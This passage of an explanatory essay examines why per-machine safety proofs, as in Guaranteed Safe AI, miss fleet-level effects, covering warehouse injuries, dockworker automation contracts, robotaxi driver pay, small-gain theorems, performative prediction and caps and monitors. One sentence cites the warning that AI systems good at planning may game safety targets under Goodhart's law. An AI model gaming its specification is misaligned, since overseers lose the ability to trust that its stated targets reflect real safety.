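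Warehouse robots could come with a valid proof that they never hit anyone, and workers' wrists and shoulders could still wear out because managers in the same building see how fast the robots can deliver goods and raise workers' targets to match. If output per worker doubled and minor injuries per worker rose by 77%, the company could truthfully report fewer minor injuries per parcel.

Simple comparisons between sites with and without robots give conflicting results. According to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. But in Amazon's own figures for 2022, robotic sites had fewer recordable injuries and fewer injuries causing lost time. These averages are weak evidence because the two groups of warehouses may handle different goods or face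 different workloads. The study is more informative because it relates injury rates to the automation of particular warehouses over several years, though managers still chose which ones to automate.

### Jobs that companies never advertise

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations. The team expected Amazon to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and about 600,000 by 2033, while selling twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

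If the team is right, Amazon could carry out much of this plan without dismissing anyone, because warehouse workers often leave. The main losers would then be people outside Amazon's headcount, namely those who would have applied for the jobs, as in Germany, and workers at competitors that could not match Amazon's costs.

There is less evidence about logistics planners, who decide routes, stock levels and delivery times. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of logisticians to grow much faster than average between 2024 and 2034, but AI has improved a great deal since that forecast. The practitioners whom HASH interviewed about medicine supply chains still wanted to approve or edit each decision, which protects planners' jobs for now. Planners could lose that protection faster than dockworkers lose theirs, because a company can install planning software without buying heavy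 equipment such as cranes.

### A contract that sets the number of crane operators

Dockworkers and their employers on the American East and Gulf coasts settle questions about automation by negotiation. A source quoted by Journal of Commerce (2024) said the dispute before the current contract centred on rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers closely in the yard. One dockworker can operate several of these cranes at once from an office.

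The *Master Contract* between USMX, the port employers' alliance, and the ILA, the dockworkers' union, dates from March 2025 and runs until September 2030. It bans remotely operated cranes for loading ships, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Employers may add more remotely operated yard cranes, but each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. If one person could otherwise run four cranes, a yard with twelve new cranes would need twelve operators at those times instead of three.

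The signed contract's new staffing minimum does not apply to existing yard cranes, which keep their current staffing. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* had described a commitment to add a job for each semi-automated crane, including at terminals that already had them.

An employer that wants other new technology must first describe its effects on safety, productivity and staffing. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to resolve the remaining issues, after which an arbitrator decides. The union can later demand an independent audit to check that the technology works as the employer said it would. A terminal in breach pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold labour.

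Basic pay for experienced dockworkers rises from $39 to $63 an hour over the contract, a 62% increase. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the deal, according to ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Such terms protect existing dockworkers. A port that grows more slowly because labour is expensive may hire fewer new workers, and its customers may pay more.

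The contract also continues the royalties that shipping companies have paid since 1960 on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. These share the gains from containers, which eliminated much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo at the docks. Two royalties of a dollar a ton each now fund extra pay, and a third funds health care. A port that handled ten million tons of such cargo a year would generate up to $20 million in extra pay, however few dockworkers it employed. A royalty takes the money from the business that saves on labour, whereas ARIA's suggested insurance against unemployment might have workers pay the premiums. However, the dockworkers' royalties go only to people who remain eligible under the contract.

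### Do automated terminals move more cargo?

USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) gives one example, chosen by employers, of a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern yard cranes. The employers say hours worked rose just as much. If so, each hour of labour moved no more cargo than before, and the gain came from fitting more containers onto the same land, which is valuable in a crowded port.

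Independent findings are less favourable to automation. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey reported that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15% to 35% but reduced their productivity by 7% to 15%. Both findings predate recent advances in AI, and better scheduling software may have raised productivity since. But if they still hold, a port can profit from automation mainly by paying fewer people, and customers elsewhere gain little to offset the workers' losses.

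The job losses are also disputed. The union blames automation for about 600 lost jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Maersk, the shipping company whose terminal the union singled out, responded with figures showing that the number of dockworkers at the two ports combined had risen from 7,331, according to the Journal of Commerce. Those figures count anyone who was paid for at least one hour, so they could rise while total hours fell. They also cannot show how many people would have worked there without automation.

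### Drivers in cities with driverless taxis

Waymo launched in Los Angeles in November 2024, according to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*. Within 21 months, driverless taxis accounted for about 15% of passengers' spending on rides in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and 16% in Phoenix. These estimates come from the data company YipitData, as reported in Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026). Human drivers have probably lost somewhat less than that, since some passengers would not otherwise have taken a ride.

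The best data on drivers come from Gridwise, which tracks their earnings. Its *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares human-driven rides in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with those in the rest of the country. The table covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026. The platforms are companies such as Uber and Lyft, which keep part of each fare.

| | Five cities with driverless taxis | Rest of the country |
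|---|---|---|
| Platform's percentage of the fare | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Platform's fee per trip | −13.8% | +19.2% |
| Bonus pay per trip | +186% | +41% |

In San Francisco, the platforms' share of the fare fell from 19% to 10.2%, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. Drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. The lower fee would add about $1.46, or roughly a tenth, to a driver's income from a typical trip, so longer hours or other changes must explain the rest of the increase. Platforms may have lowered their fee to keep enough drivers, but Gridwise cautions that its comparison cannot isolate the effect of driverless taxis.

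Other figures are worse for drivers. An earlier release from Gridwise Analytics (2026), using data to the end of 2025, reported that trips per hour had fallen nearly twice as fast in the five cities as nationwide, and that hourly pay had declined in three of them while it rose across the country. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. A drivers' union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

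A different data set shows no clear pattern. Solo, which makes tools for gig workers, compared pay in 15 metropolitan areas in 2025. Pay fell by an average of 0.75% in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix and San Francisco, and by 1.8% in the other eleven. Solo's measure combines rides with deliveries, which could hide losses among taxi drivers.

Earnings per driver are also a poor guide to how many people can still make a living from driving. If a quarter of a city's drivers quit and the rest earn 16% more each, drivers as a group earn 13% less. Researchers would need to follow individual drivers, including those who leave, as Dauth and colleagues followed German factory workers. Until then, the evidence supports only the conclusion that driverless taxis are probably taking work from human drivers, and that lower platform fees have softened the effect on pay in at least one city.

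Driverless taxis create some work too. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers who now clean and service the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports research in which the work moves to other roles rather than disappearing. But there were only about 8,000 commercial driverless taxis worldwide at the end of 2025, and their operators have a strong incentive to employ fewer staff per car as the fleets grow.

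### Normal adjustment or harm?

Many economists would treat most of these losses as ordinary adjustment, since protecting every existing job would have kept most people on farms. A driver who loses passengers to a better service is like a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop. The loss is a pecuniary externality (one that works through market prices), and somebody else usually gains from it. French firms that bought robots seem to have lowered their export prices, and German districts gained service jobs.

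Driverless taxis are not yet cheaper for passengers. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* puts average Bay Area fares at $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. People who choose Waymo anyway must value something else, perhaps its safety or privacy. Prices may fall as fleets grow and more companies compete, which would strengthen the case for adjustment.

The argument for calling the job losses a harm depends on where and how quickly they occur. In the American estimates, benefits to people in other places offset almost half of the local job loss in the national total, but those benefits don't help a town whose shops have lost their customers. The drivers most at risk also often have few alternatives. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) makes this point about London, where driverless taxis arrived in September.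 The city has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers.

The harm to drivers depends heavily on how quickly demand for them falls. Suppose 7,000 of those 120,000 drivers retire or change jobs each year, and demand for human drivers eventually halves. If this takes ten years, the number of jobs falls by 6,000 a year and nobody has to be forced out, although newcomers find few openings. If it takes two years, only 14,000 of the 60,000 surplus drivers leave voluntarily, and the other 46,000 lose their work.

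The usual reason for ignoring pecuniary externalities also depends on people being able to insure themselves or move easily to other work. Few drivers can buy insurance against their trade disappearing, and a black-cab driver who spent years memorising London's streets can't sell that knowledge elsewhere. The German results on the total number of jobs are encouraging, but they describe a change that took twenty years, whereas Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025 alone, according to Quartz.

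Slowing the switch to driverless taxis would also mean more injury crashes, if the rates Waymo reports are right. At those rates, about three more vehicles are involved in injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars. A city that wants to protect taxi drivers' livelihoods would therefore probably do better to compensate them, for instance from a royalty on each driverless trip, than to keep the cars off the road.

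## Whether a proof can be extended to cover aggregate effects

In most of the cases so far, the fleet would still have moved prices, strained a network or left people with less work even if every machine had had a valid safety proof. Engineers can try to widen the proof to cover the fleet. This works quite well for voltages and currents, but it is much harder when the outcome depends on how people respond. For prices and jobs, someone also has to decide which outcomes count as unsafe.

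### Joining proofs about separate machines

*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985, lets engineers prove things about a large system without analysing it all at once. They prove that each part behaves well if its surroundings do, then check that the parts satisfy one another's assumptions. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give the rule in a compact form. ARIA funds both researchers. A machine in state $s$ receives an input $i$, moves to a new state $u(s,i)$ and shows the outside world $v(s)$:

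$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s)\;\Rightarrow\;\gamma(v(s)).$$

Here $\varphi$ means that the state is safe, $\alpha$ is the assumption about the input, and $\gamma$ is the guarantee to others. A safe machine keeps its guarantee, and it stays safe if its input satisfies $\alpha$. To join several machines, an engineer must show that their guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply each machine's assumption.

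Take the home batteries on one street. Each assumes a supply of at least 207 volts and guarantees to draw no more than 5 kW. The street has 230 volts without them, and each charging battery lowers this by 0.8. For $n$ batteries the check is

$$230 - 0.8\,n \ge 207,$$

which holds for up to 28. The forty batteries in the earlier example fail it, so an engineer who did this calculation would have found the problem before anyone installed them. The same calculation suggests a cure. If the voltage drop is proportional to power, forty batteries pass with a limit of 3.5 kW each.

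Unlike the proof for one battery, the joint proof depends on $n$, the number of households with batteries. If a 29th household buys one, the joint proof's premise becomes false for all the others.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that assume-guarantee reasoning tests only a fixed set of parts against a property that an engineer chose in advance. Two components that each work correctly can together gain a capability that neither component's guarantee covers. For example, if one program can read customers' addresses and another can send messages, the pair can leak the addresses. A general audit for such combinations is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

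### Feedback and the number of machines

The voltage check treats each battery's power as fixed. When machines react to one another, a disturbance can travel round the network and come back larger. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, proved a condition that rules this out. Each machine must settle down by itself once its surroundings are calm. In the linear case, its deviation $x_i$ from normal obeys

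$$|x_i| \le (\text{a part that dies away}) + \sum_j g_{ij}\,|x_j| + c\,|u|,$$

where $g_{ij}$ limits how strongly machine $j$ affects machine $i$, $|x_j|$ stands for the largest deviation of machine $j$ so far, and $u$ is any disturbance from outside. The whole network is stable if the table of gains has a *spectral radius* below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which each further pass through the network could multiply a disturbance in the long run. A later paper, *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS* (2009), shows how to combine the certificates of the parts into one certificate for the whole network.

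If $n$ identical machines each affect all the others with gain $g$, the condition becomes

$$(n-1)\,g < 1.$$

Here too, the theorem's guarantee depends on $n$. With a gain of one five-millionth, it holds only up to about five million homes, which is also where the price swings stopped dying away in the earlier example.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It uses the strength of each influence but not its direction, so a fleet can fail the check even if its members stabilize one another. A failed check is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the fleet is dangerous.

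Capucci and Myers keep a similar account in a different way. Let $\varphi$ now measure how far a machine is from rest. In the linear case, their certificate requires

$$\dot\varphi \le \alpha - (1-\lambda)\,\varphi,$$

where $\dot\varphi$ is the rate of change, $\alpha$ limits the outside disturbance and $\lambda$ is the *slack*, the share of the machine's self-correction that its connections use up. Slacks add as the engineer connects more parts. If each connection uses a tenth, nine connections leave a tenth of the self-correction, and a tenth connection leaves nothing from which to prove stability. The paper is about the underlying algebra and leaves practical tools to future work.

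A proof that holds for any number of machines would be convenient. *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2019) treats a very large network of unknown size as an infinite one and derives a similar condition. This helps when each machine affects only a few others. In a row of houses where each neighbour has a gain of 0.4, the total influence on any house is at most 0.8, however long the row. But a national electricity price connects every home to every other, so the total grows with each battery sold. A manufacturer could prevent this by making each battery react half as strongly whenever the fleet doubles, but it would also need to know the size of its competitors' fleets.

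Limiting contact to neighbours is not always enough. In *Localized high-order consensus destabilizes large-scale networks* (2019), Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg studied groups of machines that try to stay in step by comparing themselves with a few neighbours. If the machines control the rate at which their acceleration changes, or something further removed from position, a rule that works in a small group makes the group unstable once it grows past a certain size. A trial with ten machines could therefore succeed without revealing the problem. In *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022), they found that machines that control their acceleration directly, such as vehicles in formation, have this problem only in certain networks where influence runs one way.

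Programs that interact in discrete steps raise the same difficulty. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether any number of copies will be safe together. According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), this remains true even when each copy has only finitely many states, but the problem can be solved in some cases where all the copies run the same code and communicate in limited ways. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) surveys results for programs whose copies have no individual identities. Sometimes checking a small number of copies, called a *cut-off*, is enough to settle whether any number is safe. A cut-off might settle whether two delivery robots can ever reserve the same loading bay, but it doesn't help when safety depends on the total number, as on a street that can take 28 batteries but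 not 29.

### Treating people as a crowd

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes an exception for people whose actions average out, which relies on the law of large numbers. Nobody knows when a particular family will boil the kettle, but the total for a million families is steady as long as they decide independently.

Suppose the demand of each of $N$ homes has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around its average, and any two homes have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the total is

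$$\sigma\sqrt{N\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}.$$

For a million independent homes that each vary by 1 kW, this gives 1 MW, which a grid operator would hardly notice. With a correlation of 0.01 between homes, it gives 100 MW. A correlation that small arises if a shared cause typically pushes every home 0.1 kW in the same direction, which adds up to 100 MW across a million homes. Adding more homes doesn't average out the shared part, because it grows in proportion to the number of homes.

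If the homes really are independent, an engineer can prove something strong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the sum of $N$ independent quantities, each with range $R$, exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more:

$$P \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{N R^2}\right).$$

If a million batteries each run independently at some power between −5 and 5 kW, the chance that their total exceeds the expected value by 30 MW at a given moment is less than one in 65 million. This calculation is wrong by gigawatts if a shared signal causes them all to charge at once, because the batteries are then no longer independent.

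Automation tends to create signals that many devices respond to at once. Families who set their own dishwashers run them at different times because they forget, go out or don't bother, and this variation helps keep total electricity demand steady. Controllers with the same software and tariff lack this variation, and a single faulty update can reach all of them overnight. Random delays, like those for British car chargers, make the devices only slightly more independent.

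An ordinary trial could miss the correlation as easily as it misses price feedback. A correlation of 0.0001 between homes would make the total demand of a million homes vary ten times as much as if the homes were independent. In a group of 1,385 homes, the size of the Californian thermostat experiments, it would add only about 7%, which researchers could easily miss. To measure it, they would have to study the total demand of very large groups of homes that share the same software.

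### Behaviour that changes with the policy

When everyone responds to a shared price, an engineer can try to model that response. The economist Robert Lucas described the main obstacle in 1976. Economists at the time used past data to estimate how people responded to things like inflation and taxes, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's past behavior had depended partly on the policies they expected. For instance, unemployment had often been low in years of high inflation. But if a government kept inflation high on purpose, firms and workers would come to expect it, and the extra jobs would disappear.

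Home batteries have the same problem. Suppose a trial with a thousand batteries finds that each one shifts 5 kW from evening to night whenever the price gap is £80 per MWh. At that rate, a million batteries would shift 5 GW. But if each gigawatt shifted raises the night price by £8 and lowers the evening price by £8, the gap shrinks as the fleet grows. If wear on the battery costs £20 per MWh, owners will stop once the gap falls to £20, which happens at 3.75 GW.

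The second prediction is better because it starts from things the fleet doesn't change, namely the cost of wear and the owners' wish to make money. Lucas recommended building models on such foundations. An engineer can do this for a battery controller by reading its code, but a family's reasons for turning up the heating are harder to write down.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned a related problem into mathematics. They studied predictions that influence the outcome, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers to another road. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a prediction model and $D(\theta)$ the pattern of data that appears once people respond to it. A company that keeps retraining its model on the latest data chooses

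$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the size of the error. The response has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if a change of one unit in the settings moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ units. Retraining then converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ measures how quickly its slope can change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so this ratio is another feedback gain.

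For a forecast of a single price with squared errors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Suppose battery owners save more energy for the evening when the forecast is high, so that each extra £1 on the forecast lowers the actual price by 80p. If a forecast of £140 leads to a price of £68, and the company uses £68 as its next forecast, the price will be £125.60. As the company repeats this, the forecasts alternate above and below £100, getting closer each time, until they settle there. If each extra £1 lowered the price by £1.20, the errors would grow.

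The theorem also requires people's response to be continuous. In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses a threshold, so no prediction is ever right. Batteries could easily cause such a jump. If they all sell whenever the forecast is above £100, and their sales push the price down to £60, a high forecast produces a low price, while a low forecast leaves the price high because the batteries don't sell. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when responses jump. Giving each battery a slightly different threshold would smooth the fleet's response.

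The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that the original theorem gives no guarantee if any of its conditions fails. Researchers have relaxed some of the other conditions. The original theorem needs a model's error to have a particular shape, which the errors of neural networks rarely have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for models without that shape, but it makes different assumptions about how people respond.

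A verifier would still need a reliable upper limit on $\varepsilon$, but Perdomo and colleagues expect that whoever deploys the model will generally not know how people respond to it. They also assume that the same model always produces the same response, so nobody learns from experience or changes habits over time. If several companies deployed models, each company's data would also depend on its competitors' models.

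A stable prediction is not necessarily good for the people it concerns. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its prediction then looks accurate, and retraining gives the bank no reason to change it.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that developers can't avoid modelling people, because the unforeseen consequences of AI affect society as much as the physical world, but he doubts they will do it well. A good physical theory has known limits, explains a lot of data with few assumptions and makes predictions. Theories from history, psychology and economics usually fall short on all three. Worden suggests admitting this by giving broad probabilities to many possible outcomes, which would make a safety checker block more actions.

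Roughgarden and Tardos proved a limit on traffic delays, an aggregate effect, using only one assumption about drivers. But such results hold only while people behave as assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, and they expect models of society to be less rigorous than models of sensors.

### Allowing any response

An engineer who can't predict what people will do can allow for everything they might do. Suppose a million homes together draw 1 GW on a normal evening, when the price is £140, and each home's connection can carry 10 kW. If every home draws the maximum, demand rises by 9 GW. If each extra gigawatt adds £8 to the price, it reaches £212.

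The engineer can then prove that the price stays below £220, but a household can learn almost nothing from this about next winter's bills. To prove that the price stays below £150, the engineer would need to know that extra demand cannot exceed 1.25 GW. If homes share that equally, each gets 2.25 kW, which is less than the roughly 3 kW a British kettle draws. The engineer would therefore have to restrict what people do instead of predicting it.

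Broad models can be worth using despite their drawbacks when the danger is serious enough. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a hypothetical guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. A checker would test every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any combination might let it in. This would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Many people would accept that loss for protection against viruses, but few would accept a limit on kettles to keep the evening price £10 lower.

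A more promising approach is to assume only a limit on how strongly people respond. If engineers are confident that no home cuts its demand by more than 0.1 kW for each £1 increase in the price, the small-gain condition covers nearly five million homes in the earlier market, whatever their habits. If the evidence supports only a limit of 0.2 kW, it covers half as many. Trials can give at least a rough estimate of this limit. By Lucas's argument, the limit may change as automation improves, so a guarantee that relies on it needs checking after deployment.

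### Caps and monitors

If a proof holds for only 28 batteries, someone must have the power to refuse the 29th. The network operator could issue permits, but it would then have to decide which 28 of forty households get one. Lowering everyone's limit to 3.5 kW would treat the households equally, but their batteries would take longer to charge. A national cap is harder to set because the effect of each extra gigawatt on the price depends on which power stations are running. A regulator would have to recalculate the cap whenever a large power station closed.

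A guarantee can also cover only a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Ammann describes a refinement that uses two controllers. An advanced controller does the work while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier doesn't have to prove the advanced controller's long-term behavior in advance, only that the next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the cautious controller can recover.

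A monitor that reduces power gradually can also go wrong, though it seems better than one that switches the batteries off, since a fleet that stops all at once can disturb the grid. Suppose each of the forty batteries aims to draw its full 5 kW when the voltage is above 212 volts, nothing below 207 volts, and a proportional amount in between. If all forty each draw another kilowatt, the voltage falls by 6.4 volts.

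If each battery jumps straight to its target once a minute, the street never settles. At 230 volts they all go to full power and the voltage falls to 198. They all stop, the voltage returns to 230, and a minute later they start again. If each battery moves only a tenth of the way towards its target every minute, they settle at about 3.1 kW and 210 volts. Within the proportional range, the distance from that resting point changes each minute by the factor

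$$1 - \eta\,(1 + 0.16\,n),$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the way that each battery moves. With forty batteries, the factor is −6.4 when they jump the whole way and 0.26 when they move a tenth. The monitor therefore needs its own stability proof, and that proof depends on the number of batteries as well.

A regulator could monitor a market in a similar way, by tracking how strongly homes respond to prices and stopping new permits as the feedback gain approaches one. But changing the settings of machines already in people's homes could take years, as it did with Germany's solar panels. Jobs are even harder to protect through monitoring, because a battery can return to a cautious mode in a minute, but withdrawing a certificate won't bring back the crane operators a port has already dismissed.

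### Whether a specification should mention prices or jobs

Most economists would be wary of treating a price change as a safety failure, since one party's loss is largely another's gain. When batteries lower the evening price, society's real saving comes from burning less of the most expensive fuel. Under the first welfare theorem, no rearrangement of the outcome of an idealised competitive market could make one person better off without making another worse off, even though everyone's choices affect prices. A specification that banned large price changes would block much of the benefit of good new technology.

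Real markets often fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Some battery owners have market power, taxi drivers can't insure against the end of their trade, and borrowing limits can force banks to sell assets at the same time. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when insurance is incomplete or information imperfect, effects that work through prices generally cause waste, and that well-chosen taxes or subsidies could in principle make everyone better off. Voters may also reasonably object to who loses, even when nothing is wasted.

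These exceptions suggest that a specification should rule out the specific failure. It could forbid software from using one customer's private data to bid for another, or require a fund to be able to survive a fall in prices without selling assets. Both rules are easier to state than an acceptable price of electricity, and neither would prevent electricity from getting cheaper.

If people do want a limit on prices or job losses, they also have to decide what to compare the result with. Ammann's rewrite of Dalrymple's thesis suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. That standard is clear for a battery fire, but for job losses it gives companies an awkward excuse. A delivery company can argue that if it had not bought planning software, a competitor would have, and the planners would have lost their jobs anyway, so its own purchase harms almost nobody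 compared with doing nothing. Every company in the industry can make the same argument, and together they may eliminate the occupation.

Fixed limits for each system have a similar flaw. If ten companies each promise to reduce employment among planners by no more than 1%, all ten can keep their word while employment falls by almost 10%. To keep the total loss below $B$, somebody has to give each company a share $b_i$ such that

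$$\sum_i b_i \le B.$$

Whoever divides up the total decides which companies may automate and how fast. A government can do this, much as it does with fishing quotas, but the division is a political choice that can't be made by verifying a proof.

The research on public deliberation that ARIA is funding could help set a limit on blackouts, which almost everyone wants to avoid. People disagree more about electricity prices, because a fall in prices saves households money but costs a power station's workers their bonus. Any compromise on prices will depend heavily on who takes part in the deliberation.

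Any simple target also invites evasion. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target, and they expect the problem to be worse with AI systems that are good at planning. A warehouse company could still stop replacing workers who leave under a specification that forbade dismissals, or halve everyone's hours under one that counted jobs.

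Prices and jobs in general therefore seem a poor fit for a safety specification. Competition law, taxes and compensation can respond to what happens, and voters can change them without anyone having to redo a proof.

### Simulations and stress tests

A simulation can include messier behaviour than a proof can handle, because it runs individual cases and doesn't have to cover them all. Analysts can give half the homes forgetful owners, add a cold week and see how the price changes. If 3,000 random runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand would fail. That confidence applies only to the simulated world, so a wrong assumption about people is as harmful here as in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with randomised testing at level 3 and strong guarantees starting at level 8.

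One failed simulation run can be more informative than thousands of successful ones, because it is enough to refute the claim that a fleet is safe if the simulated behaviour is realistic. The SAGEflex simulation refuted that claim for one local network.

Stress tests replace some simulated behaviour with answers from the people who would have to act. The Bank of England's exercise found a mismatch over loans that no amount of work on a single firm's model would have revealed. The answers are only intentions, and a firm may act differently in a real crisis.

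Engineers could use these methods to decide what is worth proving. They could enlarge a simulated fleet until something fails, find the assumption that broke, and add it to the proof, the cap or the monitor. For home batteries, the first failure would probably be in the voltage on a single street. That can happen with 29 batteries, while it would take millions to disturb the national electricity price.
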